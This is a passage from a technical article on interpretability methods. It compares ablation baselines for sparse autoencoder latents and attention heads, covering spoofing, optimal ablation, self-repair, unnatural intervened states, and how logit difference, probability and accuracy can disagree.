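The apparent threshold at −10 arises partly from measuring probabilities rather than logits. Suppose the logit difference between A and C were a straight line, 15 + c, and the other answers were negligible. The probability of A would be above 0.999 at −5, 0.993 at −10, 0.5 at −15 and 0.007 at −20, much like the reported pattern. Farrell and colleagues write that the logits also began to move between −10 and −15, so some of the threshold may be real, but the probabilities alone could not show this.

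There are two plausible explanations for why −20 worked and 0 did not. The latent may have a role that zeroing cannot expose, because zeroing leaves in place whatever other latents and the error term contribute along the decoder direction. A negative value may cancel that contribution too. Alternatively, a large negative value may create an effect of its own. The latent's firing would then only detect biology questions, and the injected vector would disrupt the model's answer.

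Farrell and colleagues tested for this kind of disruption by keeping the original latents as triggers but injecting the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions were much less effective at removing knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text. In gemma-2b-it, the model that answered the bat question, they worked as well as the original directions, so general disruption is a likely explanation there. But on the bat question, clamping other latents that fired on the prompt either changed nothing or had large side effects.

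The result in gemma-2-2b-it shows that the direction can matter, but a specific direction can still have a new effect. In the bat question, the latent fired mainly on the text of the correct option, so the edit marked that option and left the others mostly untouched. The model may have simply avoided the marked text, without forgetting anything or learning anything false. Across all 24 orders of the options, the edited model answered wrongly in 19. Random guessing would give about 18 wrong answers, so this doesn't settle whether it was avoiding the marked text.

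A more direct check would be to measure the internal state's whole component along the decoder direction on texts unrelated to biology, then set it to that level on the biology questions. If the answers changed, the model probably relied on information along this direction that zeroing had left in place. If they changed only when the component was set below its range on ordinary text, the effect would more likely come from the abnormal value.

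Until someone runs that test, the two results support different conclusions. Zeroing showed that the model did not need this latent to answer the bat question, and the negative clamp showed that a large enough edit along the same direction could change the answer.

### Clamping at the most common value

In peak ablation, Pochinkov and colleagues clamped neurons in attention heads rather than latents. They sorted each neuron's activations into narrow bins and set the neuron to the midpoint of the bin with the most activations. They reasoned that a neuron has a default activation, usually near zero, when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Setting a neuron to any constant removes the information in its variation, but a constant far from the default also adds noise.

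They ablated randomly chosen neurons in four models. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct after they ablated half of the neurons.

| Baseline | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
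| Resampling, best version | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, though only slightly less than mean ablation. In the vision transformer, zero, mean and peak ablation did about the same damage. When the researchers ablated 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa, zero ablation did better than peak ablation, at 11.2% against 6.4%.

For latents, peak ablation is usually the same as zero ablation, sometimes even when the latent fires on most tokens. Suppose a latent fires on 90 of 100 tokens, with activations spread evenly over 30 bins. Each of those bins contains 3 tokens and the bin at zero contains 10, so the peak is at zero. Wider bins could move the peak to a positive value, so the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of bin width.

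A more useful version for latents would clamp the latent at its most common positive activation. On prompts where the latent is already active, this would be much like resampling from its positive activations. If the latent is inactive, clamping would test whether an ordinary activation, rather than a multiple of the maximum, is enough to produce the behaviour. For the landmark latent, that value might be around 4, and clamping it there would change nothing on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

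## Does any baseline measure only the loss of the feature?

Every ablation replaces one value with another, and both the loss of the original and the presence of the replacement can change the output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the damage from losing the information the original value carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement, which can give later layers information that is false or that conflicts with the rest of the internal state. An experimenter who wants to know what a latent contributes usually wants to measure only deletion.

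Resampling can make the model process one prompt as if it were another, for example by turning off the plural latent on a plural subject. Zeroing the "European landmark" latent on the Eiffel Tower prompt may instead cause a conflict, because any latents for Paris or for tall buildings stay active. Later layers then receive a combination they may never have processed in training. Similarly, zeroing one of the cancelling latents that Delisle and Tan found leaves part of its partner uncancelled.

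### How a wrong value adds to the damage

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible output would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original output would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the KL divergence is infinite.

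The KL divergence from the original output is finite for the plural latent, whose activation is 4 or 0. Suppose that this latent alone determines the verb, in a task with equal numbers of plural and singular subjects. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is 3 when the latent is on and −3 when it is off. The table shows the average divergence when later layers respond in proportion to the latent's activation and when they respond only if the activation exceeds 3.

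| Replacement | Proportional response | Response only above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Value from a random donor | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Mean (2) | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Best possible constant | 0.50 | 1.36 |

With a proportional response, mean ablation leaves the model favoring neither "is" nor "are", which is reasonable without information about the subject's number. Zero ablation does no harm on singular sentences but makes the model treat every plural subject as singular. Both replacement values are the same for every prompt, so neither preserves any of the latent's information, and the extra 0.86 under zero ablation is therefore spoofing.

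With the on/off response, setting the latent to any constant makes the model treat all subjects as plural or all as singular. No value of the latent represents "number unknown", so any constant causes spoofing.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson propose to reduce spoofing as far as possible by choosing the constant that does the least harm. They call this optimal ablation. For a latent, the definition is

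g(r) = the average, over a set of prompts, of the KL divergence between the original output and the output with the latent set to r,

r* = the value of r that makes g(r) smallest.

No other input-independent replacement does less damage on average than r*. Suppose an experimenter draws the replacement at random, by any rule that ignores the prompt. Since the draw doesn't depend on the prompt, the runs in which it equals r contain the usual mix of prompts, and their average damage is g(r). The average damage over all runs is therefore an average of values of g, so it can't be lower than the smallest value of g, which is g(r*).

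Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which every draw gives the same value. The proof does not cover counterfactual patching, because there the replacement value depends on the prompt.

Any damage beyond g(r*) must come from spoofing, since r* removes the same information and does less harm. But g(r*) may also include some damage from spoofing, as the on/off latent shows. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit for components that usually carry strong and exact information about the input.

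They find the constants by gradient descent, because the output of an attention head is a vector with dozens of entries. For a latent, r is a single number, so an experimenter could try a range of values. The result would be a dose-response curve averaged over prompts, with r* at its lowest point. The experimenter should choose r* on one set of prompts and report the effect on another, because a constant fitted to the test prompts could make the damage look too small.

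### How much of the damage was avoidable in GPT-2

Li and Janson compared the baselines on a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, one at a time. The table shows the average KL divergence for each method and, for the median component, optimal ablation's KL divergence as a share of that method's.

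| Method | Average KL divergence | Optimal result as a share of this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing and about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation could be avoided without restoring any information about the prompt. Optimal ablation and patching gave similar results for the median component, but the average effect was more than eight times as high under patching, so a few components must have had much larger effects there. Heads that copy names presumably inserted wrong ones, because the donor prompts contained other names.

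The percentages may be very different for latents than for these components. The definition and the proof also apply to latents, because they cover any part of the model that an experimenter can set to a chosen value. For a rarely active latent on general text, the best constant is probably close to zero, since any other value would disturb the many tokens on which the latent is inactive. Zero-ablating latents may therefore do much less avoidable damage than zero-ablating heads.

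Even so, zeroing a latent can give later layers false information as well as remove true information. Li and Janson note that zero ablation would measure deletion accurately in a model trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero during training. Such a model learns to treat a zero as a missing value. A language model has no such training with its latents, and a landmark latent is normally at zero because the text contains no landmark. Zeroing it on the Eiffel Tower prompt can therefore indicate to later layers that the text contains no landmark.

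Optimal ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal constants caused 32% less damage than counterfactual patching, 62% less than mean ablation and 88% less than resampling. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier methods suggested. But the search fitted the constants together with the circuit, so some constants may have helped the remaining parts do the task in a new way.

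Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity on mechanisms it never used. The pruning experiment weakens that argument, because pruning succeeded on a nonsense task even without fitted constants.

### Does the replacement define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation determines the task. If they are right, there is a problem that a better constant cannot solve. Their clearest example is one of the tiny compiled transformers, which outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

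One connection runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the program uses only the position information it carries. Each position has the same code in every input. The connection is therefore unnecessary under resampling from another input, which leaves the code unchanged, but necessary under zeroing, which destroys the code. The two baselines give different correct circuits because working out the position is part of the task under zeroing but not under resampling.

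Optimal ablation does not settle this question either. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each position when they ablated single components, but one constant for all positions when they searched for circuits. In the compiled transformer, separate constants could reproduce the position codes and make the connection seem unnecessary, while a single constant would erase the codes and make it seem necessary.

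Miller and colleagues also tested the published circuit for the name task by ablating everything outside it. Resampling from prompts with three different names gave systematically lower scores than averaging over 100 such prompts. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole components but not when they ablated individual connections. Spoofing could explain part of the difference, because each donor prompt supplies particular wrong names that averaging would blend with many others.

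Spoofing is a less natural explanation for another of their results. When they ablated connections instead of whole components, and distinguished between token positions as the original circuit does, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. An experimenter who saw that score would have been much less confident in the circuit than the original researchers, whose method gave 87%.

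### Is this latent needed?

To see how far each view holds, suppose an experimenter applies optimal ablation to the "European landmark" latent on the Eiffel Tower prompt, choosing the constant using different sets of texts. The second row assumes that the best constant for that set is 2.

| Texts used to choose the constant | Best constant | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Famous Paris landmarks, all with activation 4 | 4 | 0 |
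| Half Paris landmarks, half American landmarks with activation 0 | 2 | −0.6 |
| A general corpus | close to 0 | about −1.2 |

In the first row, the latent seems unnecessary for the same reason as the "is Python" latents. The model does not need the latent to tell one Paris landmark from another, but it does need it to prefer Paris to Rome.

Li and Janson are right that two baselines can remove the same information and do different amounts of damage, so the larger number overstates the loss. But no baseline measures the loss of a latent in general, because information is always relative to a set of alternatives that the experimenter has to choose. The experimenter can test whether a latent is needed once they specify what the latent would be needed for and which texts represent the alternatives.

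On a given set of texts, optimal ablation gives an upper limit on the damage from lost information, provided that its constant does not help the model in some new way. If the measured damage is near zero, the latent's variation across those texts hardly matters. If it is large, spoofing may still be responsible, and the experimenter can check for this by looking at how later layers respond to the constant.

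### When the edited state is unnatural

Spoofing can occur without an off-distribution state, although researchers often describe it as an off-distribution problem. A donor with a singular subject can produce an ordinary internal state that makes the model choose the wrong verb. An unusual state may also do no harm. Li and Janson point out that the parts of a model depend on one another so closely that nearly any internal edit creates a combination that would not occur naturally.

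*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument for this. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the state at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the state at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough combinations, some will fall outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

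They also measured the internal states produced by three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstruction. In each case, the changed states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differed from each other. The autoencoder result is for whole reconstructions, with no individual latent edited. The result supports keeping the error term, so that the state is at least natural before the edit.

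An unnatural state is harmless if the change lies in a direction that later layers don't use. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output, even if it creates a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary text. The change matters only if the experimenter is making a claim about a part of the computation that does respond to the coordinate's size.

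The harmful cases involve a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. They then added the average difference between the two classes to inputs from class B.

| Internal state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
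|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B, example 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B, example 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the expected answer. In the first, the network uses unit 3, which no natural example activates. In the second, it uses a unit that natural examples of A also activate. Someone who looked only at the predicted class would conclude that both edits had reproduced the normal mechanism.

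The edit can also have effects that don't appear on the tested prompts. Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third class, C, to the network. With a signal of 0.8, none of the natural inputs falls into class C, but the first edited example does, because unit 3 has already moved it partway there. With a signal of 0.5, the same edit would still give class A.

These networks show what can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong in language models. Grant and colleagues say that a method can be valid even if it produces states that differ from natural ones, and that the harm depends on the claim. The risk should be higher when the edit to a latent is large or when many latents change together. An experimenter can look for unusual activity by comparing the activations of later latents after the edit with their activations on natural texts where the edited latent already has the replacement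 value.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Even an edit that removes exactly the right information can give a misleading measurement, because later layers may change what they do in response. This self-repair usually makes the measured effect smaller. McGrath and colleagues call it the Hydra effect. They measured it in attention layers of their 7-billion-parameter model by comparing each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the predicted token.

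The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets the later layers respond. The figure of about 70% compensation comes from middle layers, where self-repair was strongest across 1,209 factual prompts. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. For every layer after the 13th, the amount restored was smaller than the direct loss.

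Later attention layers accounted for only part of the compensation. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading token and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching almost all of it by layer 23. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for self-repair.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that a few neurons often accounted for most of an MLP layer's self-repair. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and the changes partly cancelled, so the few large ones could add up to more than the layer's total response.

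A later paper, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), argues that much of this is not a reaction to damage. The researchers studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons gradually and measured how much other directions in the model supported or opposed the right verdict. The study used neurons and other directions taken from the model's weights, not latents.

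The contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed reliably and roughly linearly with the strength of the original signal. For 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, the contribution rose as the signal fell. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed 2.1 against the right verdict in the intact model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal, its contribution shifted to 3.9 in favor of the right verdict. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths explained 65 to 91% of the variance at two others, depending on the model.

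The difference between a counterweight and a backup matters for interpreting an ablation. Suppose a latent adds 1.2 to the logit difference and self-repair hides 70% of that, so ablating the latent lowers the logit difference by only 0.36. The same drop could occur in a model with a counterweight or in a quite different model with a backup.

| Later part of the model | Logit difference due to both in the intact model | After zeroing the latent | Change |
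|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that always cancels 70% | 1.2 − 0.84 = 0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Backup that starts only after the ablation | 1.2 | 0.84 | −0.36 |

In both models, removing the latent changes the answer by only 0.36, so the ablation correctly measures how much the model needs the latent. With a counterweight, 0.36 is also the latent's net contribution in normal operation. With a backup, the latent contributed the full 1.2 to the original answer, and the ablation misses most of it.

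Changing the latent in small steps can help distinguish these cases. A counterweight should weaken in proportion to the signal, while a backup may do nothing until the signal is nearly gone. Ahmad and colleagues found mostly straight lines, but this does not rule out components that become active only after an ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives some independent support for the counterweight view, reporting that layers correct the output of earlier layers several times on nearly every token, even without ablation.

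The straight line also offers another way to compare baselines. Ahmad and colleagues take two matched prompts and place every replacement on a scale called the dose. If a latent has activation z on the test prompt and z′ on its partner, a replacement r has the dose

λ = 2(m − r) / (z′ − z), where m is the midpoint between z and z′.

A dose of 1 leaves the latent unchanged, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 sets it to the midpoint. Suppose the test prompt is the Eiffel Tower prompt, with activation 4. If the partner is the Brooklyn Bridge prompt, with activation 0, zero ablation has a dose of −1 and is the same as patching. If the partner is the Colosseum prompt, with activation 3.5, zero ablation has a dose of −15 and mostly removes what the two landmarks share, not the small difference between them.

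The midpoint is the closest point on this scale to pure deletion, because it removes the difference between the two prompts without inserting the opposite. Mean ablation over a balanced set gives an average dose of 0, but in Ahmad and colleagues' data the doses for individual pairs were as far as 5.1 from zero. Resampling from such a set gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on the donor. The straight-line relationship held only between −1 and 1, and the response levelled off beyond a full reversal. Baselines that give very different doses may therefore produce different amounts of apparent self-repair.

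### Evidence of self-repair for latents

McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect. Several later studies found that ablating latents did surprisingly little, but this could have other causes. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour the researchers associated with it. They concluded that ablation understates a latent's role, partly because several latents may share one representation. If so, the other latents already carried the information before the ablation, and later parts of the model did not have to compensate for it.

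*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 on the name task. The researchers found latents that each respond to a particular name. Ablating one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the right answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating 15 together lowered the average logit difference over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of them correctly. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways.

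Redundancy is possible but not needed to explain the results, because each latent affects only the prompts whose answer is the name it responds to. If the 15 names were the right answer on 57% of the prompts and each ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on those prompts, the average would fall by the reported 0.38. Accuracy would also stay high, because lowering a typical logit difference of 3.71 by 0.67 rarely changes the answer. A better test would ablate all the latents that respond to one name and measure the effect on prompts with that name as the answer.

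In other cases, the model clearly does not recover. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studied tasks that a model has to infer from examples in its prompt. On one task, zeroing nine selected latents at the final position reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. The researchers kept the error term, and when they zeroed other sets of nine latents that were active about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6%. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Some self-repair may still have occurred, but far too little to preserve the behaviour.

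If two latents back each other up, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the opposite in a model that works on gene activity in cells. Its redundancy ratio fell from 1.0 for single latents to 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples, and no combination had a larger effect than expected. The ratio probably compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones, in which case the latents' effects overlapped. This overlap is a kind of redundancy, but it does not suggest that single ablations were hiding backups. The result may not hold for language models.

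A more direct test would apply the method of McGrath and colleagues to latents, zeroing a latent once with all later layers held at their original outputs and once with those layers allowed to recompute. If the logit difference fell by 1.2 in the first run and 0.36 in the second, later layers would have offset 70% of the loss. The test would work best for latents near the end of the model. An early latent acts mainly through later layers, so holding those layers fixed would remove most of its normal effect along with any self-repair.

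## How do logit difference and probability disagree?

Suppose an experimenter sets the "European landmark" latent to 0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and in a separate run clamps it at 12. The clamp has twice the effect of the ablation when measured by logit difference, but about half the effect when measured by probability.

| | Logit difference | Probability of Paris | Log probability of Paris | Top answer |
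|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 0.844 | −0.17 | Paris |
| Set to 0 | 0.8 (−1.2) | 0.550 (−0.29) | −0.60 (−0.43) | Paris |
| Clamped at 12 | 4.4 (+2.4) | 0.987 (+0.14) | −0.01 (+0.16) | Paris |

Log probability also ranks the ablation first. Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit, doesn't change with either edit. The clamp moves the activation by 8 and the ablation by 4, so only the logit difference changes in proportion to the edit. Probability can't, because the probability of Paris starts at 0.844 and can rise by at most 0.156.

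### Why contributions add in logits

The model's final internal state is a sum of contributions from its parts, and a linear map turns that state into logits. A part that adds a fixed vector to the final state therefore adds a fixed amount to each logit, whatever the other parts contribute. This is only approximately true, because models rescale the state just before the linear map. A latent in an early layer also affects the logits through later layers, which may not respond linearly.

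Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already appeared twice. When the model has to choose between Mary and a repeated John, it always moves the logit difference by 1 in Mary's favour, but its effect on Mary's probability depends on the rest of the model. They argue that logits are closer to how the model works, because a component can easily add 1 to a logit difference but cannot easily add 0.2 to a probability.

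The softmax function turns these additions into multiplications. If an edit adds w to a token's logit, it multiplies that token's probability by exp(w), and the model then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same rule for steering in a simplified model. Before rescaling, zeroing the landmark latent multiplies the probability of Paris by 0.14 and that of Rome by 0.45, and leaves the third token's unchanged. The clean values of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 become 0.114, 0.051 and 0.042. Rescaling then gives Paris a probability of 55%.

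If an edit changes only the answer's logit, the answer's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), change by the same amount. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly derives that, if a model represents concepts as directions, the log odds between two concepts change in proportion to the steering strength. The change in probability, however, depends heavily on its starting value, as shown here for an edit that adds 2 to the answer's logit.

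| Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | +0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | +0.085 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | +0.009 |

Using logits removes this distortion, but a latent can still have different effects on different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same latents in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few latents had a consistent direction of effect on the logits.

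### Saturation and thresholds

If the answer's logit changes by a small amount δ and all the other logits stay fixed, the logit difference also changes by δ. The answer's log probability changes by about (1 − p)δ and its probability by about p(1 − p)δ, where p is the answer's probability before the change.

| Clean probability | Logit difference | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
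| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Log probability is a good measure for unlikely answers and saturates only as the answer approaches certainty. Probability barely responds to changes in the logits when the answer is either very unlikely or nearly certain. Accuracy and the answer's rank don't change until one token overtakes another.

Heimersheim and Nanda plotted these metrics for a patching experiment in GPT-2 Medium, using a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The answer's rank jumped at about layer 15. Its probability jumped at about layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly, and the log probability levelled off after that. An experimenter looking for the layer that supplies the answer could have picked a different layer depending on the metric.

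Accuracy can also make an effect of many latents look like the effect of one. *From Correlation to Cause*, the study of name latents in GPT-2, reports the following changes in accuracy and logit difference as more latents were ablated together.

| Latents ablated | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 3.47 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

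Ablating the first latent lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and ablating the other fourteen did not change it further, but the logit difference kept falling up to the tenth. The accuracy drop could be a single prompt out of 64. If so, the first latent may have changed the result only on a prompt that was already close to the threshold.

Rank can hide an effect in the same way. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zeroed latents that each respond to a single word. In 31 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the word's logit significantly more than zeroing comparable latents did. But for 97.7% of the latents, the word's rank at most doubled.

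Cho and colleagues conclude that other latents carry the same information. That may be right, but the rank test is also coarse, since a word could fall from 40th to 80th place and still pass. The contrast is also not purely between metrics, because the logits are the model's final output, while the ranks come from applying the model's last step directly to the state at the ablated layer.

An image classifier provides a cleaner comparison. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) zeroed eight latents one at a time in a network that identifies aircraft, using the 50 image patches on which each latent fired most strongly. The table also shows the effect of blurring the part of the image around each patch.

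| Average effect | Latent zeroed everywhere | Random latent zeroed everywhere | Image region blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the right answer's logit | 0.098 | 0.000 | 4.503 |
| Fall in its lead over the strongest rival | 0.113 | 0.001 | 4.909 |
| Fall in its probability | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.321 |
| Predictions that changed | 0% | 0% | 22% |

Sharma concludes that no single latent is decisive, and the unchanged predictions support this. Neither the predictions nor the rounded probabilities differ between the chosen latents and random ones, but the logits show that the chosen latents had a small, specific effect.

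### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

The most detailed comparison of probability with logit difference covers attention heads and MLP layers, not latents. In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of five adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, at each token of a factual prompt. Meng and colleagues had suggested that the model recalls a fact at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda therefore divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

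| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly dominates under probability, but under logit difference it is slightly ahead when Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject and behind when they added noise. The gap between the metrics also appeared with other numbers of layers, and they confirmed the finding in GPT-J.

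They don't explain the gap, but the exponential in the softmax could produce a similar one. Suppose a corrupted prompt leaves the answer with log odds of −6, a probability of 0.002. Restoring one part of the model adds 3 to the log odds, which raises the probability to 0.047. Restoring another part instead adds 4, which raises it to 0.119. The second effect is a third larger in logits but 2.6 times as large in probability.

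The same would happen with two latents, and restoring them in sequence would create a further problem, because whichever came second would be credited with most of the increase in probability. If the weaker latent came first, it would add 0.045 and the stronger one would then add 0.68. In the opposite order, the stronger latent would add 0.12 and the weaker one 0.61.

In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda used the name task, in which two attention heads of GPT-2 Small lower the right name's logit. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the repeated name, they detected both heads with logit difference but missed head 11.10 with probability. They counted a harmful head as detected only if the effect of restoring it was more than two standard deviations below the average. The average was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the cutoff was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022.

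No head could have scored below −0.03, because the right name's probability on the corrupted prompt was already only 0.03. With noise, the name's probability was 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both.

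Dividing by the corrupted probability doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and Nanda tried a metric that includes the relative change in the answer's probability, taken from an earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J. When they replaced the numbers in the prompt, the metric peaked extremely sharply at certain layers. They traced the peak to a tiny denominator, which magnified the differences between layers.

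Probability did better than logit difference in one test, where it was less sensitive but more consistent. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the logit difference flagged seven combinations of head and position after token replacement, and probability flagged two. With noise instead, the logit difference flagged a larger and quite different set, including some early heads, while probability flagged the same two. Earlier work had identified those two heads as the ones that directly supply the answer.

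### A latent that suppresses the answer

A latent can behave like head 11.10. Suppose a latent lowers the logit of Paris by 2, and an experimenter patches its activation into a prompt where Paris has a probability of 0.03. The probability falls by only 0.026, but it would fall by 0.38 on a prompt where Paris started at 0.5. The logit difference between Paris and Rome falls by 2 in both cases, as long as the latent doesn't change the logit of Rome.

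Zero ablation has the opposite problem, because removing a suppressor raises the answer's probability, which cannot exceed 1. In the "Turkish" example from Guo and colleagues, zeroing the latent raised the answer's log odds by 0.23. If the answer's probability had started at 0.99, the same rise would have brought it only to 0.992, and the latent would have looked irrelevant. Suppressors are therefore harder to detect from changes in probability on prompts that the model answers confidently. Log probability has the same weakness near 1, but it would work well on the patched prompt, where Paris starts at 0.03.

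### Where the logit difference misleads

Logit difference is now the usual choice for patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes scores based on it as standard, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says it is often more informative than one token's raw probability. But it uses only two logits, so it doesn't change when both move equally.

Suppose the invented autoencoder also had a "city name" latent that adds 2 to the logits of both Paris and Rome. Zeroing it leaves the logit difference at 2, but the probability of Paris falls from 0.844 to 0.665 because the third token's logit stays the same while both cities' logits fall. Zhang and Nanda count logit difference's insensitivity to such changes as an advantage, because a head that boosts all names is not part of the mechanism that chooses between them. This is reasonable when studying why the model prefers Paris to Rome, but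 the metric misses the latent that matters most to why the model names a city at all.

The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison. Zeroing the landmark latent lowers the logit for Paris by 1.2 relative to Rome, but by 2 relative to the third token. A badly chosen wrong answer can hide a change in the model's answer. With the latent clamped at −2.2, Paris still leads Rome by 0.14, but the third token now has a higher logit than both.

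Some tasks have many wrong answers. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tasks, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where any number above 45 is right. Their score was the sum of the later years' logits minus the sum of the earlier years' logits. There are 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so a latent that added 1 to every year's logit would raise the score by 9 without favouring later years. Using averages instead of sums would avoid this.

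Another option is to compare the answer with its strongest rival, as Sharma did. This changed the order of the latents.

| What the latent mainly responds to | Fall in the answer's logit | Fall in its lead over the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 0.081 | 0.033 |
| Passenger windows on airliners | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| Rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 | 0.073 | 0.114 |

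Removing any of the three latents lowers the right answer's logit by about the same amount, but removing the landing-gear latent reduces the answer's lead over the strongest rival class three to seven times as much as removing either of the others. The window latent presumably supports several kinds of airliner at once, so removing it barely changes the lead. However, the strongest rival can change after an edit, in which case the metric compares the answer with one class before the edit and a different class after it.

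*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) also uses the strongest rival, but takes both scores from a probe, a separate classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. Its results therefore show how ablating latents changes the probe's output, which may differ from the effect on the model's next word.

Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a logit difference can improve just because an edit lowers the wrong answer's logit. The risk is greatest when an experimenter tries to restore an answer, because the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability on the corrupted prompt. For example, suppose the experimenter patches a latent into a Colosseum prompt to make the model answer Paris, but the edit merely halves every logit. Rome's lead over Paris also halves, so the logit difference improves even though the model still prefers Rome.

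| | Rome | Paris | Each of 10,000 other tokens | Paris minus Rome | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 12 | 8 | 0 | −4 | 0.017 |
| After the edit | 6 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0.005 |

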